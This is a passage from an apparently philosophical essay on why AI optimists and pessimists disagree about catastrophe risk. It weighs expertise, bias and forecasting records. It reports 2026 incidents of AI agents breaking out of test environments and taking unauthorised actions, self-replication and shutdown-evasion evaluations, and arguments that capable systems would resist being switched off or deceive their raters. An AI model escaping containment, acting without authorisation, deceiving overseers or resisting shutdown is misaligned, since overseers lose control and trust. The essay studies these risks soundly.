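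"Existential catastrophe" meant only extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its annual output below a trillion dollars for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of prosperous but powerless people would not have counted. The participants also made forecasts about less extreme outcomes.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
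| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, within the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups barely moved towards each other, and some of the movement had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. They would presumably have heard about that without the discussion.

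The last two rows cover extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Widening the question in this way brought the forecasts much closer. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but for the broader list of outcomes by 2100 it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years brought the medians close together, because the sceptics placed most of the danger after 2100. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

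Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics thought catastrophe less likely because they doubted that such AI would have goals that led it to kill everyone, that it could easily do so, and that society would fail to respond.

The study in effect applied Kornblith's test. The organisers gave the sceptics the arguments that worry the concerned group, along with people who could explain them. Afterwards the sceptics could summarise those arguments well, but they still thought extinction very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that poor engagement and misunderstanding do not explain the disagreement. They allow that some deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

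Part of the disagreement may come from what people believed before the discussions began. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the many less intelligent species that died out after humans appeared, and was readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. King notes that, on some accounts, background beliefs like these are part of a person's evidence. If so, the two groups never had the same evidence, and eight weeks of discussion could not have given it to them. Otherwise, they shared most of the relevant evidence but weighed it differently. Either way, giving the sceptics more to read seems unlikely to have helped.

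The study is less informative about optimistic AI researchers, because most of its sceptics were general forecasters. Some of them admitted that they lacked the expertise to judge technical questions, which Pope and LeCun would be unlikely to say of themselves. A researcher who has spent years training models has evidence that a superforecaster cannot get from essays, and might respond differently to the pessimists' arguments. The concerned group also included no one who was nearly certain of catastrophe. Its highest estimate was 65% at the start and 55% at the end. The study had only 22 participants, and the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly.

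### What each group said would change its mind

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions about the near future whose answers would change their estimates. For each one, they forecast how likely the event was by 2030 and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The crux that would most reduce disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%.

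If testers did reach that conclusion, the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%, and the median concerned estimate would stay at 25%. If they didn't, the concerned median would fall to about 23%. Even this question, the best that Rosenberg and colleagues found, would leave the groups far apart. They calculated that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned participant lowering their estimate after a "no", since both groups expected that answer.

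The concerned participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some would become more worried because it would suggest that dangerous AI was closer than they had thought, while others would be slightly reassured that evaluators had caught the ability in time. One sceptic thought the abilities might exist in only the weakest form and would prompt people to strengthen their safeguards.

Other questions would change only one side's estimates. Both groups put the chance of a convincing theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 at 5%. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median to 2% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged. If three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but most of the sceptics would not revise theirs. The sceptics cared more about the opinions of other superforecasters.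 The two groups could therefore receive the same news and disagree about whether it was evidence. Sharing information does not solve that problem, because each side would first have to persuade the other that the source deserves trust.

### Replication and shutdown in 2026

The replication question remains open until the end of 2030, and published tests have not settled it. *SOCK* (2025), a proposal for a benchmark of self-replication, notes that recent studies have reported AI systems that can copy themselves without human help. But it criticises those experiments for often leaving out persistence, the ability to keep running across different computing environments, and for not accounting enough for limits on money and computing power. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) add that earlier studies mainly examined whether agents could replicate when told to. Such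 tests can show that an agent is able to replicate, but not that it tends to do so unprompted.

Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of its developer's control, installing them on other machines and keeping them running. They tested five leading models of the time and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many component tasks and were improving rapidly. More capable models have appeared since, so this result should not reassure anyone about the systems of 2026.

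The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that RepliBench tests the components of replication rather than the whole process. The tests also run in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. Failure at an essential step is good evidence that a model can't replicate, but a model that passes every step separately might still fail to carry them out in sequence against real companies trying to stop it.

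The wording of the crux is also ambiguous. To "evade deactivation", a model might only need to keep spare copies on several rented servers, or it might have to break into well-guarded data centres and hide there, which would be far harder and far more alarming. Two people could therefore read the same test report in 2030 and disagree about whether it had answered the question. Even so, the reported successes since 2023 make the sceptics' 1% look harder to defend than when they chose it.

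### The agent incidents as a test

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had broken out of test environments and taken unauthorised actions. The disclosures gave optimists and pessimists access to the same accounts of what had been private evidence, so the incidents are a natural test of whether new public evidence brings their views closer together.

The participants in the 2023 study had considered something similar. They estimated the chance that, by 2030, a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after it had shown power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking without instructions or getting around its developers' attempts to restrict it. The median sceptic put the chance at 5% and the median concerned participant at 30%. The 2026 incidents resemble some of those examples, although a developer that pauses or contains a system has not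 necessarily tried to disable it. The participants did not expect a "yes" to produce agreement. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and the median concerned participant at 30%.

Public statements by prominent people since the incidents also show little sign of convergence. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which fits his low opinion of present systems. On that view, a breakout would be a security failure rather than a step towards losing control of the world. Soares used milder words than before in his September 2026 article, which came after the first disclosures, but that is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

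Neither needs to ignore the evidence to react like this. Suppose Nadia thinks incidents of this kind had a 95% chance of happening if AI is heading for catastrophe and an 80% chance if it isn't. She expected them either way, so they raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 95% to about 96%. Owen would have given them a 60% chance if catastrophe is coming and 40% if it isn't, so his estimate rises from 5% to about 7%. Both have become more worried, but the gap between them has shrunk by less than two percentage points. To reach 50%, Owen would have to think the incidents were 19 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

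These probabilities are invented, and statements from LeCun and Soares cannot show how less famous researchers reacted. People nearer the middle of the range are more likely to have shifted, because they have more room to change their minds. The researcher surveys that AI Impacts and Hanania cite date from 2023 and 2024, too early to capture such a shift. A new survey with the same questions would test for it better than more interviews would.

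LeCun knew about the incidents and was commenting on them directly, so missing evidence would not be a good explanation for his calm. A pessimist who thinks he should have been more alarmed would have to argue that he misjudged what the incidents meant.

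## Whether optimists have the relevant competence

A pessimist who says that LeCun misjudged the 2026 incidents is questioning his competence. The pessimist can hardly deny that LeCun, who helped create the methods behind modern AI, understands how it works. The charge must be that this understanding is not enough to judge whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Which skill the question calls for

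At least four kinds of skill are relevant to judging catastrophe risk: machine learning research, theoretical work on alignment, forecasting of new technology, and knowledge of how institutions handle hazards. Different people would rank highest in each.

LeCun is far more skilled at machine learning research than Yudkowsky, whose work is mostly theoretical. But Hinton is as skilled as LeCun, and he estimates the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares are stronger than LeCun in theoretical work on alignment, but Christiano and Pope are also strong in it, and their estimates are much lower than Yudkowsky's and Soares's. Superforecasters have the best records in general forecasting, and the sceptics in the 2023 study, most of whom were superforecasters, ended with a median estimate of 0.12%. If the main question is how institutions handle hazards, a historian of industrial accidents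 may be a better judge than any of them.

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls a question "hybridized" if answering it well takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. His examples include the cause of the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is also a hybridized question. Pessimists who treat alignment theory as the only relevant skill leave out much of what the question requires, as do optimists who treat machine learning that way.

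Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence and enough skill at evaluating it. He counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, even though many of Newton's views were mistaken. By this standard, LeCun and Yudkowsky can both be experts on parts of the question of catastrophe risk.

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) sets a stricter standard: an expert must hold a large body of true beliefs about a field's main questions. Someone who is largely wrong about those questions may still know the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it, but they are an expert only in a weak sense. We can already check whether optimists have this weaker expertise, because they can show that they know the arguments, but we can't check whether they have the stronger kind until we know who is right.

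### Judging outside one's field

Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack expertise. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the claims and found no such effects. Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, not to their investigating those questions.

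LeCun draws on his expertise in machine learning when he argues that language models cannot predict what their actions will do in the physical world, but his claim in Seoul that AI development is safer than building jet aircraft, given proper safety standards, goes beyond that expertise. The comparison depends on how regulators and manufacturers keep aircraft safe, which an aviation engineer knows better than he does. It also depends on whether developers could find the faults in a very capable AI system by similar methods, which is a central question in alignment research.

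Yudkowsky is experienced in reasoning about what a very capable system with given goals would do. He is less experienced in predicting which goals training will produce, a question on which people who train networks have relevant evidence and skills. His analogy with evolution also involves biology, and his claim that every existing plan will fail involves politics.

According to Ballantyne, people who realise that they are trespassing have a reason to become less confident, unless they have a good defence. He considers three defences: that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that the evidence from the trespasser's own field is conclusive, and that the trespasser's skills carry over.

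LeCun could use the first defence by saying that alignment theorists speculate about systems that don't exist. Yudkowsky could use it by saying that machine learning researchers have studied only weak systems, which reveal little about strong ones. Ballantyne accepts this defence against astrology, but warns that calling a field worthless is much easier than reliably recognising that it is. An outsider usually has to learn a good deal about a field before he can tell that it is worthless.

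The second defence is weak for both men. If the evidence were conclusive, we would expect others who know it well to agree. But Hinton, who knows deep learning as well as LeCun does, is far more worried than LeCun, and Christiano, who knows alignment theory, is far less certain of catastrophe than Yudkowsky.

The third defence depends on whether skills transfer, which psychologists have studied for more than a century. In one experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. But transfer often fails even between tasks that look alike. Children in Brazil who could do sums while selling food in the street could not solve similar ones with pencil and paper in a classroom. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried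 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old its captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

Ballantyne remarks that the boys in Cincinnati would have reason to trust their training if a new target were also under water, but not if it were in a liquid with different properties. The same is true of a researcher's experience with present AI systems. LeCun's skills would carry over to a superintelligent system that resembled today's networks in the ways that matter for safety, but many of them might not if the system differed as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The two sides disagree about how similar the systems would be, so Nadia can't treat her own answer as neutral evidence that LeCun's skills fail to transfer, and Owen can't simply assume that Yudkowsky's reasoning about idealised agents fails to apply to trained networks.

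Trespassers who lack a defence can either acquire the missing expertise or stick to narrower questions. Ballantyne also lets them make conditional claims about what would follow if another field established something. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is such a claim. But that claim is still hybridized, because it depends on what training does and on whether anyone could contain the result.

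So Ballantyne's argument counts against both Yudkowsky's near-certainty and LeCun's estimate of roughly zero. It counts less against someone who estimates 20%, because that is a less confident claim. Ballantyne does not say how much confidence a trespasser should lose, and the two sides would probably disagree about what estimate to adopt after losing it, because they start from different background beliefs.

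Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but they argue that this is not enough to justify trespassing. A trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the other field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously. Ballantyne similarly recommends working with a colleague from the other field who can test one's answer. In this dispute, much would depend on which colleague one chose. If Yudkowsky consulted a researcher who trains models, Pope would tell him something quite different from what Hubinger would.

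Experts can also go badly wrong inside their own field. *Peer Idealization and Internal Examples in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2020) treats Pauling as a case of this, since the effects of vitamin C on the body are a topic in biochemistry. Its author has no training in biochemistry but, after reading some of the studies, claims to be a better judge than Pauling of this one topic, though a far worse judge of the rest of the field. LeCun could likewise be an excellent judge of neural networks and still be a poor judge of one narrow question about them. But the author knows Pauling was wrong because researchers had tested his claims, whereas a pessimist has no such tests to show that LeCun is wrong about superintelligence.

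### How an outsider could tell who is competent

Goldman proposed his five signs of expertise for novices, who have no opinion of their own on the disputed question or do not trust the one they have. He contrasts novices with scientists, who often rate one another partly by whether they agree. Nadia is not a novice, but if Independence is correct, she has to set aside her reasoning about catastrophe when she rates Owen. That leaves her with much the same signs a novice would use.

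The first sign is how well each side argues. A novice often can't assess the premises of a technical argument, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first expert has greater expertise. He gives much less weight to quick and fluent replies, because debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more than their opponents.

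The second is how many other experts agree. Goldman warns that further agreement may add no evidence. Suppose a well-known professor is an optimist and a former student of his agrees. Her agreement is further evidence only if she is more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong. If the probability is 80% either way, her agreement adds nothing. If it is 80% when he is right and 40% when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that he is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, shares Goldman's doubts about counting experts, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general. A possible exception is a student who chose her professor because his earlier judgments had proved sound, since her choice is some evidence that he is reliable.

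Credentials are the third sign. Goldman points out that established experts grant them to certify that someone has mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. LeCun's Turing Award is therefore excellent evidence that he understands deep learning, but weaker evidence about his judgment of catastrophe risk, which the award's judges did not assess. Alignment theorists have fewer credentials, partly because their field is young, so comparing credentials would favour LeCun even if he knew less about alignment than they do.

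The other two signs are a person's track record and their interests and biases. They matter a good deal here because the first three do so little to distinguish the two sides.

Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that widespread disagreement makes experts hard to identify, because people in such disputes also tend to disagree about surrounding issues and about who the experts are. A novice therefore has no neutral way to identify them. The problem is worst if she treats experts as authorities, whose word replaces her own reasons, because she then relies entirely on having chosen the right one. Lackey thinks the novice should instead treat experts as advisers and weigh what they say with her other evidence, as jurors do when each side in a trial calls its own expert.

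A novice can tell which adviser explains the issues more clearly and answers questions more openly, even if she can't tell which is right. This would help a newcomer learn from both Yudkowsky and Pope. It is less useful to Nadia, who needs to know how likely Owen is to be right, because a clear and patient teacher may still be mistaken about extinction. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further than Lackey and argues that we should stop looking for a way for novices to choose between experts.

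### Why nobody has had the right practice

Expert intuition is sometimes reliable even when the expert can't explain it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how much to trust it, agreed in a 2009 paper that this requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had enough practice with good feedback to learn its regularities. An experienced nurse who senses that a baby is ill can meet both conditions, because she has seen many babies and soon found out which ones were ill.

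A machine learning researcher also gets plenty of feedback. When he changes how a model learns, he often finds out within days whether his hunch was right. After twenty years of this, his intuitions about training deserve respect. But all his feedback has come from systems that could not have taken control from their developers. An alignment theorist gets less feedback, since many of her claims concern systems nobody has built.

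Neither optimists nor pessimists have ever had feedback on their predictions about extinction. An optimist who predicted every year that AI would not wipe out humanity would have a perfect record so far. A pessimist who expected extinction only after AI surpassed humans at everything would have one too, so their track records can't be used to distinguish between them.

Goldman explains how novices can normally verify expertise that they lack. Most people today can't say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. If someone repeatedly answers such questions correctly in advance, observers can infer that she has special knowledge. This works best when a question has many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then unlikely. Engineers faced such a question when they had to find a series of steps that would land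 a spacecraft on the moon. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a yes-or-no question, so the side that turns out to be right could have been lucky, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to check which side was right.

### Track records on nearer questions

The available track records concern smaller questions than catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists forecast existential risks and nearer-term events. In 2025 it checked the near-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute judged from recent benchmark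 results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

These errors count against some optimists much more than others. Of the two earlier optimists who both put the risk at 5.4%, one thinks dangerously capable AI has only a 6% chance of arriving, while the other thinks it has only a 6% chance of causing catastrophe if it arrives. If both came to think it was 95% likely to arrive, the first optimist's estimate would rise to about 86%, but the second's would rise only to 5.7%. A poor record of predicting AI progress is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate like the first, but hardly any reason to distrust Pope, who already expected progress to continue.

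Yudkowsky's record suggests the opposite error. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) gives six examples of what Garfinkel considered overconfidence. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet to arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI more capable than humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he said that a few programmers with little computing power would likely write an AI that could improve itself, and suggested that economic output might then grow by a factor of 10^20 in not much more than a week. AI progress since then has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had accused him of underrating.

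Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. He thinks Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to support a roughly 50% chance of doom, and that Yudkowsky later put too much weight on an argument from theorems about rational choice. He also says that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had not publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel admits that he picked the examples because they were bad, and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He concludes only that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. That would be a reason to treat Yudkowsky as a peer of other serious researchers, and it does not justify an optimist in rating him below them.

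Critics replied that anyone who makes bold claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that many people with cleaner records have made fewer predictions. They added that people who care about these risks had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas is different from assigning accurate probabilities to them. Someone may be the first to notice a danger and still overestimate it. This seems right, and it matters for peerhood because nearly everyone in the dispute now takes the danger seriously, and they disagree about its size. Garfinkel later conceded, however, that he had not adequately defended his claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, and said he might drop the example about rational choice.

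Being right about capabilities is only weak evidence of being right about catastrophe. Yudkowsky could have been wrong about when and how powerful AI would arrive, yet be right about what it would do. An optimist who predicted every benchmark result could still be wrong about whether training gives very capable systems the intended goals. General habits, such as overconfidence, may carry over between these questions better than knowledge does. If someone has been overconfident about nanotechnology, his own programming and the speed of AI progress, we can reasonably suspect that he is overconfident about catastrophe too. We can reasonably suspect the same of an expert who keeps dismissing developments that then happen.

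Track records on questions closer to the dispute would be more useful, such as whether a safety method that works on one model will still work on a larger one, or whether a model will deceive its overseers after a change in its training. The twenty predictions on which Nadia and Owen disagreed were of this kind. Such a record would still cover only systems that people could correct, but it would depend on the skills each side accuses the other of lacking.

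### Money and other sources of bias

People may have the right skills and still use them badly because they want a particular answer, so freedom from bias is part of competence. Goldman says that if a novice has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the other more. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to study their most promising drugs, which could explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about company research.

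Employees of AI companies often own shares that would lose much of their value if governments halted development, which gives them a motive to believe the risk is small. Their optimism is still some evidence. Suppose 96% of employees would be optimists if no catastrophe were coming, and 80% would be if one were. An employee's optimism is then only 1.2 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is, and hearing it would lower Nadia's estimate of the risk from 95% to about 94%. If the figures for people with no stake were 75% and 25%, hearing from an optimist among them would instead lower her estimate from 95% to about 86%.

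Under the same assumptions, an employee's alarm is stronger evidence of catastrophe than an outsider's. If a catastrophe were coming, 20% of employees would be alarmed, compared with 4% if none were. Alarm is therefore five times as likely among employees if a catastrophe is coming, but only three times as likely among outsiders. If Owen starts at 5%, he should rise to about 21% after hearing the employee, or about 14% after hearing the outsider. The numbers are invented, but they show why Hubinger's warnings may deserve more attention because he works at Anthropic.

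Financial interests can also favour pessimism. A company may attract investors by describing its product as powerful enough to be dangerous. An institute that warns of extinction needs donations, and an author who does the same wants readers. Goldman notes that researchers may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence when they compete for funding. LeCun also has a professional interest in language models being limited, because he is promoting a different approach.

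*Peer Idealization* suggests that van Inwagen's disagreement with Lewis about free will may have a simpler explanation than an insight that can't be put into words. Lewis might have underrated one of the arguments, or van Inwagen's views on religion might have influenced his judgment. Tact discourages philosophers from raising such possibilities about people they know and admire. AI researchers who have worked together for years have the same reason for tact, and may call one another peers partly out of courtesy.

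But bias is a good reason to downgrade someone only if the evidence for it does not depend on the conclusion they reached. Suppose Nadia reasons that any impartial expert would see that catastrophe is likely, so Owen must be biased. Her first step assumes that she is right about catastrophe. Owen could equally argue that no impartial expert would be so alarmed, and each would then be accusing the other of bias with no evidence except their disagreement. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science when its studies went against him. To support that charge, he needed evidence beyond the negative results, such as altered records or a badly run trial.

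Nadia would have better evidence if Owen's estimate had fallen sharply in the month he received his shares, even though he had read nothing new. She might also notice that he demands several replications of any experiment in which a model deceives its overseers, but accepts reassuring results from a company's press release. She could establish either without deciding how likely catastrophe is. Finding that shareholders are more optimistic than other researchers would be weaker evidence, because optimists may be more willing to join AI companies, just as people already alarmed by the arguments may be more willing to work on alignment.

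## Whether optimists have engaged with the hardest arguments

Suppose Nadia finds no sign of bias in Owen and accepts that he understands neural networks as well as anyone. She may still think he has never grappled with the problems that make alignment hard. This is a promising reason to give his view less weight, because she can check what he has read and answered without first deciding how likely catastrophe is.

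### The charge, premise by premise

In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky said that more hopeful researchers "have not run into the actual problems of alignment" and were waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics". Pope responds to the interview in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

Yudkowsky had explained the reasoning a year earlier, in a numbered list of 43 points about why AI is likely to kill everyone. Bright young scientists, he wrote, often take on a problem with great confidence, ignore the veterans who warn them, and learn only by failing why it is so difficult. His example was the 1956 Dartmouth project, whose organisers helped found AI research. They expected a carefully chosen group to make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. He argued that such overconfidence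 usually does little lasting harm, because the scientists survive their failures and become veterans in turn. But if the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody can learn from it. He concluded that researchers who can foresee becoming cynical should become cynical straight away.

As an argument for downgrading optimists, the charge goes like this:

1. Nobody can judge the risk of catastrophe well without having faced certain problems.
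2. Optimists have not faced them.
3. So where optimists and pessimists disagree, the optimists are more likely to be wrong.

The conclusion also requires that pessimists have faced these problems themselves and that facing them makes a person's estimate more accurate. If neither side had faced them, both would be poor judges, and Nadia would have no reason to prefer her own opinion.

Yudkowsky lists the problems he has in mind. Developers have to train a system where it can do no great harm, then hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions where it could kill everyone. Some faults, such as a tendency to deceive developers about what the system wants, may appear only in very capable systems. Training acts on outward behaviour, and nobody has a general way to use it to give a system a particular goal or to check that the system has that goal. A system with almost any goal has a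 reason to resist being switched off. MIRI worked on this problem and, Yudkowsky reports, failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. He thinks most of the danger comes from having to get all this right on the first attempt that matters.

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an answer on the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain what they would count as engaging with their case. They reject weighing the number of hopeful stories against the number of gloomy ones. Someone could write hundreds of stories in which, two hundred years from now, there are exactly eight whales and all of them are purple, without making that outcome any likelier. They think a good future with superintelligence is a similarly narrow target, because current methods give people very little control over what a system steers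 towards, and most of the possible directions are bad. By this standard, an optimist would engage with the argument by explaining why training would hit the narrow target, not just by describing AI curing diseases.

### What counts as engaging with an argument

People can engage with an argument to four degrees. They may have heard it, be able to state it to its author's satisfaction, have answered it, or have also responded to the reply to their answer.

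People do not always go through these stages in order. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's list, drew a long discussion. One commenter doubted the orthogonality thesis, arguing that the AI systems companies have built don't have wildly inhuman goals. Another replied that the thesis is only that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal, not that training will produce a random goal. The first commenter had heard the thesis and offered an answer without first stating it as its defenders understand it.

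Even careful critics can misread the arguments they are answering. One reviewer went through Yudkowsky's list point by point, but agreed to remove a section after a reader objected that it misunderstood him. Other readers then disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's point was false, unproven or misread.

Stating an argument to its author's satisfaction is also an awkward test because the author judges the result. Yudkowsky could reject every summary an optimist gave him, and nobody could tell whether the summaries were bad or his standard was too high. It would be fairer to ask several people who accept the argument whether a summary is accurate. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study came close to passing such a test, since they could summarise the concerned group's arguments well.

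Optimists can respond to a rejoinder only if pessimists have made it and put it where critics can find it. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls one critic's arguments "not new and well-answered" by the book's underlying arguments, but grants that the answers may be hard to pick up from a short, non-technical book. A critic who hears this still doesn't know what the answers are.

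### LeCun, Pope and Christiano

LeCun has clearly heard the pessimists' conclusion, and he put his own p(doom) below 1% in a 2023 post that Field cites. It is harder to say how far he has engaged with their arguments. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that weak systems can be made to behave well, but they deny that this is good evidence about much stronger ones. To answer them, LeCun would have to explain why it is good evidence. His remark that progress comes gradually is closer to an answer, because developers who move in small steps may find a fault before it becomes fatal.

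None of this shows whether he could state the pessimists' case as they would, or whether he has considered their replies. But he was speaking to general audiences, so newspaper reports of his talks are unlikely to contain a detailed rebuttal. Nadia should treat his level of engagement as unknown rather than assume it is low.

Pope has engaged much further. He wrote his objections partly because he had seen people complain that optimists tended not to address the pessimists' specific arguments, and he went through Yudkowsky's interview in order, quoting the claims he rejected. He also answered the narrow-target argument two years before Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated it with whales. In the interview, Yudkowsky described the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replied that the minds developers could build in the near future occupy a very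 small part of that space. Few learning methods work well, and most available training data comes from human writing, so he expects these systems to resemble humans more than Yudkowsky's description implies. As evidence that trained networks vary less than their size would allow, he cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by changing only 40 of them.

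Yudkowsky's list contains a possible reply. False beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but a goal that fits what developers rewarded in training can lead to disaster elsewhere without being corrected. So two systems might learn the same picture of the world and still pursue different goals. Pope argues that data shapes behaviour as well as beliefs. He says developers' success in giving models a particular tendency roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it, and there are many examples of people acting on human values. The remaining dispute is whether a system that has learned to act on human values in familiar situations would still do so after becoming far more powerful. The experiment with the image classifier can't settle this.

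Christiano is not an optimist as defined here, but his last public estimate of 10 to 20% makes him less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He has debated Yudkowsky at length, so he has answered the arguments and heard many of the rejoinders. If facing the hardest problems reliably made people nearly certain of catastrophe, he should be nearly certain too. A pessimist who thinks Christiano is wrong would have to say that he misjudged the arguments, since he has plainly not ignored them.

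One source of their disagreement was how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano calls the change "slow" if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He once gave this a probability of about 70%, but a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that he now puts it at 40%. If that is right, he now thinks rapid change is more likely, though this doesn't mean his estimate of catastrophe risk has changed.

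### Pope's reply to the analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which left humans with goals other than the one it selected them for.

Pope answers by separating what sets up a learning process from what stores the learning. Genes set up the brain and its rewards, as training code sets up an AI, while the connections between brain cells store what a person learns, as a network's weights do for an AI. Evolution changed the genes and had very little direct influence on what each person learned, whereas training changes the weights directly. So Pope thinks it is a mistake to treat our ancestors as humans in training and modern people as the same system in use, because modern people are newly trained systems that grew up in a different environment.

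His example is ice cream. Our ancestors never ate any, but they had reward circuits that responded to sugar, fat and salt. When people today eat ice cream, those circuits respond, and people come to want more. On this account, nothing strange happened between training and use, because each person learned the preference by being rewarded for eating ice cream. Pope thinks developers should therefore avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, especially as developers often don't know exactly what their learned reward functions will reward.

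Yudkowsky anticipated part of this in 2022, when he predicted that readers would point to differences between evolution and gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. He replied that evolution is the only optimising process we have observed producing a general intelligence, and that this intelligence stopped following the original goal only late in the process, but then quickly. He also raised a problem for Pope's advice. Developers may unknowingly reward bad actions, because human raters make systematic errors and a capable system can earn rewards by deceiving them.

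Pope's distinction seems to me to weaken the analogy considerably, because a single example is poor evidence about training if such a different mechanism produced it. But the problem of deceived raters doesn't depend on evolution. An optimist who accepts Pope's whole argument about ice cream still has to explain how developers would recognise a bad action by a system that understood the situation better than they did.

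### An objection that missed, and a second attempt

Another exchange went further because Yudkowsky replied to Pope directly. In the interview, Yudkowsky had described how quickly AI overtook people at the board game Go. Within about two years, programs went from competing with professionals to teaching themselves the game without human examples. He added that these programs were not the sort of AI that "gets smarter as you run it", and he seemed to suggest that progress could be even more sudden once developers built that sort.

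Pope objected that current models do get smarter as developers train them, and get better at learning from further data. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had "completely misunderstood" him, and that he had meant GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody uses it, whereas a person keeps learning throughout life. Pope, who says he has read a lot of Yudkowsky's work, had not expected him to compare a human lifetime with a single use of a trained model.

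Pope published the correction and then argued that the clarified claim was wrong too. Developers usually let a model attempt many tasks and judge the results before updating it, but he said this was a choice. DeepMind could have programmed its Go system to learn after every move instead of only after complete games. Other researchers had already built systems that learn while they run, and those systems did not need dramatically less data. Pope concluded that current methods already learn continuously, though somewhat badly, and are gradually improving, so there is no single breakthrough left to make in this area that would suddenly push AI past human abilities.

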